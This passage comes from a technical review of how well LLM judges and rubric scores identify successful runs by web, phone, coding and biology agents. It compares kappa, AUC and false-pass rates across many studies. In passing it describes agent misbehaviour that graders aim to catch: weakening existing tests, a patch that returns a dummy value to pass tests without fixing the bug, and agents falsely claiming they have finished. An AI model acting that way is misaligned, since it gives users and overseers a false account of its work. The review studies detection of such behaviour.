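The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with one another holds for raw agreement or for informed labels, but not for kappa in the blind stage. In that stage, two annotators agreed on 79.6% of runs, and the verifier agreed with the human labels on 79%. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.57 between the annotators and 0.39 between the verifier and the human labels. The verifier marked 91 of the 106 runs as failures, so chance alone would produce about 66% agreement with the human labels, compared with 53% between the annotators.

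The informed labels also put the older judges at a disadvantage, because the labels had moved toward the Universal Verifier's verdicts. The Universal Verifier is probably still the best of the three, since it also had a large lead on the 140 runs, but its true margin on the 106 runs is likely smaller than the table shows.

### How much does the rubric contribute?

Rosset and colleagues argue that the gains come from the verifier's design and not from a stronger model. Their evidence is that moving the older judges to GPT-5.2 reduced false passes but increased false fails, so kappa improved only modestly or even fell. But running the Universal Verifier with other models shows that the model matters a great deal as well. On the 140 runs, the team first had each model write and score its own rubrics, and then had each model score rubrics written by GPT-5.2. These are the outcome results for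 five of the seven models:

| Model | Kappa, own rubric | False passes | Kappa, GPT-5.2's rubric | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 36% | 0.54 | 34% |
| o4-mini | 0.59 | 15% | 0.66 | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 5% | 0.70 | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 17% | 0.74 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0% | 0.68 | 0% |

The Universal Verifier's design does help. With GPT-4o, its kappa is 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge. With o4-mini, its kappa is 0.59, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge. But with GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier passes more than a third of the failed runs, so its near-zero false-pass rate depends on using a strong and rather strict model.

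Replacing a model's own rubric with one from GPT-5.2 made little difference, except perhaps for o4-mini and GPT-5.1. Most of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs described earlier. This is compatible with the team's estimate that better rubrics gave about half of the gains, because the estimate is about the instructions for writing rubrics, and the experiment changed only the model that followed them. Once the instructions are good, several models may write adequate rubrics. Neither result isolates the effect of having a rubric at all. Measuring that would require testing the verifier with the same screenshots, checks and model but no criteria.

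The team also had Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, try to redesign the verifier. The agent received the design principles and the code, with placeholders in place of the roughly 2,000 lines of prompts. It could keep a change only if kappa improved without a rise in false passes. In about a day, its verifier's kappa leveled off around 0.55, while the human expert's had reached about 0.7 after three weeks. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual cases, whereas the human had made large conceptual changes, such as separating minor faults from critical ones after seeing good runs fail over trivia.

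Starting from the expert's finished prompts, the agent improved on the expert's best result, but it was hard to tell improvements from luck. According to the team, the most effective change was to show the rubric score to the model that decides the outcome, and to require that model to find a specific critical fault before failing a run that scored 95% or more. When the agent measured the same version again, kappa dropped to 0.64, and the agent noted in its log that the earlier result had been lucky. The agent also discarded another set of changes because kappa got worse in one trial, then accepted the same set after the baseline was remeasured. All of this was done on the 140 development runs, so nobody knows how much of the final gain would carry over to new tasks.

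### What happens if the rubric score is used as the verdict

The human labels show why process can't substitute for outcome. The error rates on the 140 runs imply that people judged the process successful in 106 and the outcome successful in 81, so at least 25 runs had a good process but a failed outcome. A judge that reproduced the human process labels perfectly, and used them to decide whether a run succeeded, would pass at least 25 of the 59 failed runs, or 42%.

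The verifier's rubric scores agree with people's judgments of process about as well as people agree with each other. Annotators scored the 106 runs on the same criteria as the verifier, and its scores had a correlation of 0.61 with theirs, compared with 0.62 between two annotators. At a cut-off of 0.8, the verifier's kappa with human process labels was 0.43, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.36. People evidently agree less about how well an agent worked than about whether it succeeded.

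Microsoft nevertheless uses the process score to select training data. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes collecting runs on live websites and keeping those that score at least 0.8 on the rubric and pass separate checks on efficiency and on asking the user for permission. This makes some sense if the aim is to teach good habits, since an agent that honestly reports a login wall is worth imitating. But a score of 0.8 doesn't guarantee that the user got what they asked for. For their simulated websites, Awadallah and colleagues compare the database before and after each run that is supposed to change something, which is closer to a test of the outcome.

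A cut-off on a score can agree very well with human judgments of success. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), three annotators reviewed 960 runs in 16 applications without seeing the judge's score. They judged 475 of the 480 runs that scored at least 0.75 to be full successes and the other five to be partial successes. Of the 480 runs below the cut-off, they judged 25 to be full successes. After weighting the runs to reflect how often the judge accepted runs in each application, kappa was 0.94, far higher than in the web studies. This may be partly because fewer of these runs were borderline, but we can't tell from the agreement figures alone whether that is so, or how much the judge's criteria contributed.

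### Phone agents and rubrics that people corrected

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps that belong to one fictional user. A typical task is to find a Chipotle order in one app, the matching charge in a banking app and the receipt in the mail app, and then write down any difference in price. Claude Code drafted the tasks with access to the apps' code and data, and an automated pipeline generated the criteria. People then carried out every task themselves and corrected 44 of the 175 candidates, fixing problems such as flights that didn't exist and criteria that no agent could meet. The rubrics are therefore model-written, but people checked them much more than they checked the Universal Verifier's. The final 133 tasks average 8.4 criteria each.

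The judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, reads the whole trace and returns a verdict on every criterion and on the task in one call. Jang and colleagues had people grade 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 in the same way:

| Comparison with people | Result |
|---|---|
| Success or failure of the task | 89% agreement, kappa 0.77 |
| Individual criteria | 86% agreement, kappa 0.69 |
| Share of criteria met per run | Correlation 0.85, average gap 0.10 |

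The correlation of 0.85 is between the judge's rubric scores and a person's. It shows that the judge applies the criteria much as people do, but not that the score predicts success. With access to a text description of the screen, Opus met 81% of the criteria on average but completed only 52% of the tasks. If its successful runs met nearly all the criteria, its failed runs met about 60% on average.

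For each agent, the share of runs that met every criterion was within about 2.3 percentage points of the share that the judge passed overall. This agreement is encouraging for the rubrics, but the same model gave the criterion grades and the overall verdict in the same reply, so it may have just kept them consistent.

Judging each step separately was much worse than judging the whole trace. The step-by-step judge saw one screenshot at a time, and a criterion counted as met if any screenshot appeared to show it. This judge wrongly passed 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the whole-trace judge. People marked about a third of the 1,094 criteria as unmet, so the step-by-step judge passed roughly half of the unmet criteria and the whole-trace judge about a fifth. Kappa for task success fell from 0.77 with the whole-trace judge to 0.61 with the step-by-step judge.

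This is partly because each screenshot adds another chance of error. Suppose each has a 1% chance of making an unmet criterion look met. Opus took 34 steps on average, so if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁴, or 29%. A screenshot can also show something that was true only briefly, such as an item in a cart that the agent later removed, and the agent still keeps the point.

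The whole-trace judge's agreement with annotators was lower for other agents. Kappa was 0.60 on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.49 on 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash. These samples are small, and each run had only one annotator. Agreement also depended on which model was the judge, and a larger model wasn't always better. On the 128 Opus runs, kappa was 0.79 with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge but only 0.51 with the full GPT-5.4, which wrongly failed 27 runs and wrongly passed one.

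The judge's accuracy also depended on the type of criterion. It made no mistakes on 27 criteria about tapping or selecting something, but was wrong on about 15% of those about what the agent reported to the user. Whether the user got what they wanted often depends on these reporting criteria.

### Does a judge need a rubric at all?

The largest test of phone judges suggests that listing sub-goals isn't enough to beat a simple verdict. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 Android runs by four agents in 59 apps, each labeled by two to four people. They compared judges from existing benchmarks with a simple one that reads up to 48 screenshots and the list of actions, and then gives a verdict. One of the existing methods, from a benchmark called A3, is close to a rubric. A model breaks the task into "essential states", the sub-goals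 that a successful run must reach, and then checks each one by moving through the screenshots a few at a time. Here is the accuracy of each, using five models:

| Model | Essential states | Simple verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.1% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.7% | 90.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 81.9% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3% | 86.0% |

The simple judge did better with every model and used less than a fifth as many tokens in the GPT-5-mini comparison. With GPT-5-mini, even a simple judge that saw only the last screenshot reached 83.8%. These results are evidence against one way of using model-written sub-goals, but the sub-goals themselves may have been adequate. The errors may have come from the narrow view of the screenshots, since a judge that sees a few screens at a time can miss how they fit together. The Universal Verifier instead searches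 the whole run for evidence on each criterion.

WebJudge did better on the same phone runs. With GPT-5-mini, its accuracy was 87.6%, still about three points below the simple judge, and it used 20 times as many tokens. Its accuracy and precision imply that it passed about 8% of the failed runs and failed about 16% of the successful ones, compared with 14% and 5% for the simple judge. Someone who wants to keep failed runs out of a training set might therefore prefer WebJudge despite its lower accuracy.

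Judges without rubrics still mistake some unfinished tasks for finished ones, a serious weakness that a good rubric could address. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges, without rubrics, on 1,019 human-labeled runs on the web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7%, but its accuracy fell to 69.7% on 284 hard runs, most of which had divided the human annotators. Across all the models, false passes outnumbered false fails by three to one, and most errors came from accepting an unfinished task. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the text of its reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which of the last few screenshots the judges saw made almost no difference. A rubric that requires evidence for each part of the task ought to help with runs in which the agent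 wrongly says it has finished.

It's unclear how often rubric scores identify successful runs. In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a judge in which one model picks milestones after seeing the run, another checks them, and a reviewer looks for gaps before the final verdict. On 1,409 runs labeled by the benchmarks' own automatic checks, it was on average 7.7 percentage points more accurate than a judge that sees only the last two screens. The simpler judge's average was low partly because of GPT-5-mini, which accepted only 3% of the successful runs with that method. Without GPT-5-mini, the simpler judge's average accuracy would be 77.1% instead of 73.9%.

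*VeriCUA* retests OS-Themis, using Gemini 3 Flash for every judge. OS-Themis beat a plain judge by one or two points on recorded runs from AndroidWorld and OSWorld, but scored two points lower on OSReward and four points lower on WebArena. On OSReward's hard runs, its accuracy was 65.7%, against 57.4% for the plain judge. However, 70% of those runs are failures, so a stricter judge tends to get higher accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which weights successes and failures equally, was 63.2% for OS-Themis and 64.8% for the plain judge. A judge based on key points also had higher accuracy than the plain judge on the hard runs but lower balanced accuracy. Both judges mainly failed more runs than the plain judge did, and were no better at telling successes from failures.

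### Rubrics written after inspecting the computer

*VeriCUA*'s own verifier did improve the balanced figure on the hard runs, to 68.3%. Unlike the Universal Verifier, it inspects the recording or the computer before writing its rubric, to find out, for example, where an unfamiliar app stores its notes. It can use what it finds to decide where to look for evidence, but it may require only what the user's instruction calls for, so that the agent's run doesn't influence what counts as success. It then checks each requirement with screenshots, files or database queries, and doesn't accept the agent's claims as proof.

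On the full OSReward set, this verifier scored 87.2%, five points more than the plain judge in the same paper. But Sun and colleagues report 87.0% for Gemini 3 Flash with their plain prompt. Although the two studies may have used slightly different versions of the model, the comparison suggests most of the five-point gain on ordinary runs could come from a weak baseline. The gain on hard runs is more convincing, because Gemini's balanced figure on those runs was only 65.2% with the OSReward prompt.

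The benefit is larger when the verifier can inspect the computer after the run. Here are the results against the official checks of three benchmarks, with ScienceBoard covering scientific software:

| Benchmark | False passes, plain judge | False passes, VeriCUA | Successes passed, plain judge | Successes passed, VeriCUA | VeriCUA undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 69.7% | 87.9% | 18% |
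| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 75.0% | 71.3% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 5.4% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 30% |

The verifier gives no verdict when the evidence is insufficient or its repeated checks disagree, and the table counts those runs as failed. This lowers the false-pass rate, but it can't explain the whole improvement. A judge that merely failed more runs would also pass fewer successful runs, and VeriCUA passed as many or more of them on two of the three benchmarks.

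These comparisons change both the rubric and the evidence, so they can't show whether it is better to write the criteria before or after looking at the computer. In another test, on AndroidWorld, letting the verifier read files and app data as well as the screen settled more cases without adding false passes. Access to the final state therefore accounts for at least part of the gain. On recorded WebArena runs, which gave the verifier less evidence, the rubric check left 23% of cases unresolved. For those, the verifier used the verdict of a plain judge that had read the trace once.

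## Do rubric scores identify successful runs in coding, tool use and science?

Rubric scores separate correct code changes from incorrect ones fairly well. They are weaker evidence that an agent has drawn the right conclusion from scientific data. In the main biology study, experts wrote the criteria and four judges gave similar scores, but more than half of the runs in the top-scoring tenth had the wrong answer. For agents that call software tools, most published correlations compare rubric scores with human ratings of quality rather than with success.

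### Grading code without running it

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from twelve open-source Python projects. An agent gets a bug report or feature request along with the project's code, and submits a patch (a set of changes to that code). The patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the agent hasn't seen.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tested whether a rubric could stand in for these tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each project as it stood before the official fix, without access to the hidden tests or the project's history. It then wrote criteria on four axes:

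- **File change:** the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient.
- **Spec alignment:** the patch does what the report asks for.
- **Integrity:** the agent hasn't weakened existing tests, renamed things throughout the project or made other unrelated changes.
- **Runtime:** the new code should behave as intended when it runs.

Each criterion had a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 marked each one as met or unmet, and the score was the weighted share of criteria met. GPT-5 saw the problem, the rubric and the patch, but not the agent's trace, because an agent's stated reasoning can sway a judge. The study therefore measures how well a rubric can grade an agent's output, but not its process.

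A fairly weak model, Qwen3-32B, attempted every problem 16 times, producing about 8,000 patches. Patches that passed the tests mostly scored between 0.85 and 1, while scores for failing patches varied widely and were often around 0.4 to 0.5. The AUC was 0.886.

That figure flatters the rubric somewhat, because it pools patches from all 500 problems. Many of its pairs compare a success on an easy problem with a failure on a hard one, so a score that only reflected difficulty would also beat 0.5. Choosing the best of 16 patches for the same problem removes this advantage. Here is the share of problems solved by the chosen patch, including results for a second agent, Qwen3-Coder:

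| How the patch is chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other 15 patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5's direct verdict on each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric score | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Qwen3-32B produced at least one passing patch for 51.4% of the problems. On those, selecting with the rubric yielded a passing patch 79% of the time, compared with 72% for the direct verdict and 44% for a random choice. Across the two agents, the rubric's lead over the direct verdict was 18 to 20 problems out of 500. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so neither lead would be convincing alone, but the rubric did better with both agents.

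### Where the advantage comes from

Much of the advantage seems to come from exploring the project. When Claude wrote the criteria from the problem description alone, the result for Qwen3-32B fell by 4.0 points to 36.6%, slightly below the direct verdict. For Qwen3-Coder it fell by only 1.4 points and stayed above the direct verdict. The judge giving the direct verdict couldn't explore the project either, so comparing it with the rubric doesn't show how much the criteria would add for a judge that had explored the project. But Claude also explored the project before writing its tests and its own fix, and the rubric beat both, so criteria seem to be a good way of passing on what Claude found.

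In one pair of criteria, Claude asked for a change to whichever file generates the HTML for keyboard shortcuts when it had no access to the code, and named the class and file to change when it did. A judge can check the second version directly against the patch, but would also have to fail a correct fix made somewhere else.

The choice of rubric writer mattered much more than the choice of judge. When rubrics were used to choose among Qwen3-Coder's patches, those from the three best writers led to about 54% of problems being solved. Rubrics that Qwen3-Coder wrote for its own patches led to about 45%, and those from Qwen3-32B to about 43%, not far above the 39.6% for a random choice. Some of Qwen3-32B's rubrics were malformed and gave every patch a score of zero, which made the choice random. Setting those aside would raise its figure only to about 44%, so the criteria themselves were most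 of the problem. Replacing the judge GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting raised the result from 52.6% to 55.0%.

Rosset and colleagues found the opposite for web tasks, where switching to rubrics written by a better model made little difference. This is probably because users usually state most of what they want in a web request, while someone writing a rubric from a bug report has to work out how the code should behave.

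### Stronger agents are harder to grade

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) applied an adapted version of the method to 7,291 patches from 15 systems on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the rubrics and GPT-5.4 judged the patches, about half of which had passed the tests. The study compared patches only with others for the same problem, and the average AUC was 0.826 over the 400 problems with both passing and failing patches. The scores ranked every passing patch above every failing one on 109 of these problems, but did no better than chance on 35.

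The team had tuned the rubric writer's instructions on 85 of the 500 problems. The average AUC was slightly higher on the other problems, at 0.838, so the tuning didn't inflate the result.

The file change, spec alignment and runtime axes each had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.77, but integrity had only 0.583. A patch can leave the rest of the project intact without fixing the bug, so a high integrity score is weak evidence of success, even though a maintainer would care about integrity.

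Passing patches scored 0.836 on average and failing ones 0.513. But 17.9% of failing patches scored at least as high as the passing average, and 7.8% of passing patches scored no higher than the failing average.

These averages combine very different results for different agents. Passing patches scored 0.48 higher than failing ones on average for the weakest system, but only 0.062 higher for the strongest. Strong agents' failures are evidently harder to see, since about 30% of the strongest system's failed patches had passed at least some of the tests for the fix, compared with 4% of the weakest system's. For current agents, the score will therefore probably predict success less well than the overall AUC suggests.

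*LLM-as-a-Verifier* supports the same conclusion, although it grades differently. Its judge chose among three patches per problem, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three agents solved 76.1% of the problems on average, the judge's choices solved 78.2%, and perfect choices would have solved 84.4%. The judge therefore achieved a quarter of the possible gain over the average, compared with 62% for the rubrics on Qwen3-32B's patches. Always using Claude's patch would have solved only seven fewer problems than the judge's choices did, a difference of 1.4 points.

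Scores also depend on which rubric the language model happens to write. When Gerek and colleagues generated three rubrics for each of 100 problems, the same patch's score differed by about 0.11 on average between rubrics. Judging a patch again with the same rubric typically moved its score by only about 0.02. The ranking of patches was about equally accurate with all three sets of rubrics, with an average AUC between 0.818 and 0.842. But a patch close to a cut-off could easily pass with one rubric and fail with another.

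Only 59 of the 500 official fixes met every criterion in their rubrics, so requiring all criteria to be met would reject 88% of the solutions that the projects accepted.

### The tests can be wrong too

Some of the disagreements come from flawed tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them (82 problems). OpenAI has stopped using the benchmark for its newest models, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The audited problems were unusually hard, so the rate doesn't apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark, but the 82 flawed ones mean that at least 16% of it is affected.

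In one audited problem, the report was a request to show Python type hints in diagrams. The tests import a helper function called get_annotation, which the report never mentions, so a working solution without that function fails. Gerek and colleagues found a similar case in the web framework Django, which crashed when given a year outside the permitted range. Thirteen of the 15 systems caught the error with the code that already handled other invalid dates. Nine of those patches changed only the relevant file and got a perfect rubric score. All 15 systems failed because the tests required the text "0-0-0", which is not in the report.

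A faulty patch can also pass the tests. Another Django report asked that default sorting fields stop affecting how a database query groups its results. One patch also removed sorting fields that a programmer had requested explicitly, and the tests didn't catch the error. The rubric did, and the patch scored 0.083, but it lost most of its points on other criteria. Some of these wrongly required the official fix's approach, and the judge misgraded others.

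In other cases the rubric or judge was clearly at fault. A patch for the astronomy library Astropy scored 0.943 even though a badly formed line stopped the code from loading. For a third Django problem, four patches made the same effective change and nothing else, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

A short calculation shows how far faulty tests could lower a grader's measured accuracy. Suppose a perfect grader gives all correct patches one score and all incorrect patches a lower one. Let e be the share of test-failing patches that are really correct, and f the share of test-passing patches that are really wrong. Measured against the tests, the grader's AUC is

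AUC = 1 − (e + f) / 2

With e at 10% and f at 4%, a perfect grader would have an AUC of 0.93. e and f would have to add up to about 35% to lower that to the observed 0.826. That seems too high, especially since this AUC excludes the 65 problems that no system solved, which would include any whose tests reject every reasonable solution. Faulty tests probably account for some of the disagreement, but not most of it.

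Using 100 problems, Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. They asked GPT-5 to classify the criteria behind the low scores. It judged 54% of the criteria useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. In one example, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed because one part of the code received an empty value. The patch returned a dummy box of zero size whenever this happened, which passed the tests without fixing the cause. GPT-5 judged the other 46% of criteria too specific, redundant or at odds with the task.

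The 54% is weak evidence that the rubrics find real faults, because GPT-5 had also judged those criteria unmet in the first place. The audit didn't cover patches that scored well but failed the tests, which matter more to someone who wants to accept patches without running them.

Switching to a newer benchmark may not help much. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the intended replacement, are broken.

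Another concern is that the rubric writer may have seen the official fixes in training. Gerek and colleagues found that the rubric separated passing patches from failures with an AUC of 0.872 when the passing patches resembled the official fix, and 0.763 when they were written differently. The gap could come from the rubric writer remembering the official fixes, or from criteria that are too specific about how to fix the bug. Either way, 0.763 may be closer to what a company would get on private code that allows several solutions.

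### AdaRubric's step-by-step scores

Ding's AdaRubric, described earlier, grades every step of the trace on five generated dimensions instead of grading the final product. With each score, GPT-4o also estimates the step's relevance to that dimension from 0 to 1. The paper combines the steps with this formula:

dimension score = (w₁c₁s₁ + … + wₖcₖsₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here s is a step's score, c is its relevance, and w is a weight that rises toward the end of the run, so the last step counts about 1.65 times as much as the first. In the formula as printed, irrelevant steps lower the overall score. If two equally weighted steps both score 5 but have relevance 1 and 0.2, the result is (5 + 1) / 2 = 3. A proof in the appendix also divides by the relevance values, which would give 5, so the main formula may be a misprint.

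Ding tested the scores on web tasks (WebArena), chains of calls to online services (ToolBench), and a mix of coding, operating-system and database tasks (AgentBench). Three annotators rated 300 pairs of traces from each. For SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of coding problems, the comparison was with the tests. These are the Pearson correlations:

| Method | WebArena, human ratings | ToolBench, human ratings | AgentBench, human ratings | SWE-bench Lite, tests |
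|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating, no rubric | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Generated dimensions | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Generated dimensions, with a cut-off for each | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The first three columns are about the quality of a run, not whether it succeeded. The annotators used a scale from 1 to 5, and a run that went well until the last step could get a high rating from both them and GPT-4o. This leaves very little evidence about success in tool use. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark for agents that adapt to a user's preferences, does compare rubric scores with a measure of task success. More successful models get higher average scores, but that doesn't show whether, when the same model makes two runs, the one with the higher score is more likely to have succeeded.

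On SWE-bench, Ding's rubric scores correlated surprisingly strongly with success. If the scores of successful and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.72 implies an AUC of at least 0.93, and 0.77 implies at least 0.95. Both AUCs are higher than the 0.886 that Raghavendra and colleagues got with newer models and a separate rubric for each problem. Ding used GPT-4o and one rubric for all the problems, with dimensions such as issue understanding and patch minimality.

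Grading the trace might help, because it can show that the agent's own tests failed. But the result covers only 300 runs by three systems, and Ding presents it as a check on generality rather than a full study. I would put more weight on the larger studies of patches until someone repeats Ding's test with a current judge.

The paper also tests how much the generated dimensions contribute. On WebArena, the scores' correlation with human ratings was 0.51 with fixed generic dimensions, 0.65 with a template for the domain, 0.72 with generated dimensions but no relevance weights, and 0.79 with the full method. Ding concludes that adapting the rubric to the task is the main source of the gain. Dimensions suited to the task did do better, but two thirds of the rise from 0.51 to 0.72 came with the domain template, which doesn't require a model to generate dimensions for each task.

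The size of the benefit also depends on the baseline. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4o scored each step on generic dimensions (helpfulness, fluency and safety), using as many calls as the full method, and reached a correlation of 0.68. The full method beat this baseline by 0.11, compared with 0.28 in the other test, where generic dimensions reached 0.51. The paper doesn't explain why the two baseline scores are so different. It also gives different correlations, from 0.71 to 0.75, for the full method without a cut-off for each dimension.

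Ding examined 50 cases in which the scores and the human ratings disagreed. The largest group, 32%, came from long tasks with an all-or-nothing goal, where most steps can be good even when the result is wrong.

### Expert criteria for biology

All the tasks in *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) are of this kind. Agents receive measurements from individual cells, such as which genes are active, and must answer a scientific question without being told which method to use. The 21 tasks come from five studies, on subjects such as melanoma, aging and lung damage from COVID-19. The agent chooses its answer from a fixed vocabulary, and software checks whether the answer matches the expected conclusion. The researchers kept only conclusions that they could reproduce from the data, but they acknowledge that the check can reject a valid answer they did not foresee.

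People wrote the criteria after reproducing the analysis and reading traces from several models. The criteria cover "chokepoints", the researchers' term for decisions that any sound analysis should get right, such as comparing the correct groups of cells. Four language models graded the traces, and the researchers averaged their scores.

A month earlier, the same company, LatchBio, had published a similar study of data that also record where cells lie in a tissue. Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, call that benchmark SpatialBench-Long. The results are much alike:

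| | scBench-Long | SpatialBench-Long |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,068 | 792 |
| Runs with the right answer | 11.7% | 5.9% |
| Average score of successful runs | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| Average score of failed runs | 58.7% | 45.8% |
| Correlation between score and success | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Success rate in the top-scoring tenth | 44% | 34% |
| Average correlation between two judges | 0.90 | 0.93 |

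A high score is still informative. In scBench-Long, 47 of the 106 runs with scores in the top tenth succeeded, nearly four times the overall rate. But someone who accepted only those runs would accept more wrong conclusions than right ones and miss over 60% of the successes.

The agents often did the analysis well but misinterpreted the results. In one melanoma task, they had to find the immune cells that react most strongly to the tumor. Many agents chose cells with high levels of two well-known marker proteins, CD39 and PD-1. The task instead required them to combine evidence of which cells were physically attached to tumor cells with evidence of which had multiplied.

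Another task asked whether one family of signals dominated the communication between human and monkey cells in an embryo. Agents tended to name the family with the most interactions, although no family clearly dominated after accounting for direction and for how the reference database was built. Only 2 of 50 runs passed. In a third task, agents correctly found programs that were more active in tumor cells attached to immune cells, but claimed that the data showed what had caused the activity. No agent passed. In each case, an agent could have earned most of the points before making the mistake that caused it to fail.

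### How reliable scores can predict weakly

Judges that correlate at 0.90 leave very little room for random error. Random error lowers a correlation by a factor equal to the square root of the score's reliability. For an average of four judges who correlate at 0.90 with one another, the standard formula gives

reliability = (4 × 0.90) / (1 + 3 × 0.90) = 0.97

The square root is about 0.99, so the correlation would still be about 0.29 if the judges were perfectly consistent. Adding more judges of the same kind would waste money, because they already agree on how much of the analysis the agent did properly, which is what the rubric measures.

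Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for the analysis and one for the conclusion. An agent that gets everything right except the conclusion scores 0.9, while another that reaches the right conclusion by a route the rubric doesn't cover might score 0.6. All four judges could agree on both scores, but the failed run would still rank above the successful one because of the masking described earlier. Making the conclusion a must-have would help only if the judge can recognize the right conclusion, which usually means putting the answer in the rubric.

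The scores also vary with the agent's style. In SpatialBench-Long, Diks and colleagues adjusted the scores for the task and for how well the final answer did. Models' average scores still ranged from 26.8 points below expected to 11.6 points above. That 38.4-point spread is wider than the 26-point gap between successful and failed runs, so a high score may depend as much on which model did the work as on whether it succeeded.

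Differences in task difficulty don't explain the weak correlation between rubric scores and success. The scores had a correlation of 0.36 with how often the same model solved the same task, and 0.34 when the researchers compared only runs on the same task.

The correlation of 0.29 understates how well the scores separate successful runs from failed ones, because even a useful score has a low correlation with success when successes are rare. If the scores of successful and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.77 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46 when half the runs succeed, but only about 0.32 when 11.7% do.

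### Why the results differ

The same approximation puts the studies on a more equal footing. In the last column, I have estimated the correlation that each would report if half of its runs had succeeded:

| Study | What the judge graded | Success rate | AUC | Reported correlation | Estimate at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Patch | 22.6% | 0.886 | Not reported | 0.65 |
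| Gerek and colleagues | Patch | 50.5% | 0.826, same problem only | Not reported | 0.56 |
| Ding, SWE-bench Lite | Trace | Not reported | Not reported | 0.72 to 0.77 | Unknown |
| scBench-Long | Trace | 11.7% | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| SpatialBench-Long | Trace | 5.9% | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The estimate for Gerek and colleagues uses their published averages and spreads because their AUC compares only patches for the same problem. Rare successes explain much of the apparent gap between 0.77 and 0.29, but the biology scores still identify successful runs less well than the code scores do.

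The results probably differ because some rubrics test the outcome more directly than others. A patch contains the whole solution, so a criterion about the patch usually tests the result. The biology rubrics mostly cover the steps towards an answer, and many agents can complete most of those steps. As coding agents improve, their failed patches also meet most of the criteria, and the gap in scores between successes and failures almost disappears.

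The ground truth also differs. Code tests usually accept any patch that behaves correctly, despite the flaws described above. The biology check requires an exact match, so an answer with one wrong item fails even if the rest is right. In the 75 runs that Diks and colleagues read closely, there were two kinds of failure with high rubric scores. In one, the answer was partly correct. In the other, the agent did most of the work but chose the wrong final answer. A rubric that gives partial credit will disagree with an exact check in such cases, however good its criteria are.

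The experts' criteria had the lowest AUCs, so who wrote the criteria can't fully explain the pattern. Models might still write worse criteria than biologists, because they would have to know which comparisons matter in each experiment, and the agents' mistakes suggest that they often wouldn't. None of these studies graded the same runs with both expert-written and model-written criteria, so the difference between the two in scientific work is still unmeasured.

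## Do rubric scores give the right success rates and the right ranking of agents?

Neither the share of runs that a judge passes nor the average rubric score is a reliable measure of an agent's true success rate. The judge's mistakes distort the pass rate, sometimes by tens of percentage points, and the average score measures partial progress. Rankings are more reliable when agents differ widely in performance, but they can also be wrong. On one biology benchmark, two agents solved the same number of runs but had average rubric scores of about 63% and 46.5%.

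### How a judge's errors change the success rate

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and 500 of them succeed. On the 140 labeled runs described earlier, Rosset and colleagues found that their Universal Verifier wrongly failed 32% of the successful runs and wrongly passed 1% of the failed ones. At those rates it would pass 340 successes and 5 failures, giving a measured success rate of 34.5%. WebVoyager's original judge wrongly failed 24% of the successes and wrongly passed 45% of the failures. It would pass 380 successes and 225 failures, giving a measured success rate of 60.5%.

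In general,

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

where p is the true success rate, q is the rate according to the judge, a is the false-pass rate as a share of failed runs, and b is the false-fail rate as a share of successful runs. These are the results for three true rates:

| True success rate | According to the Universal Verifier | According to WebVoyager's judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7% | 48.1% |
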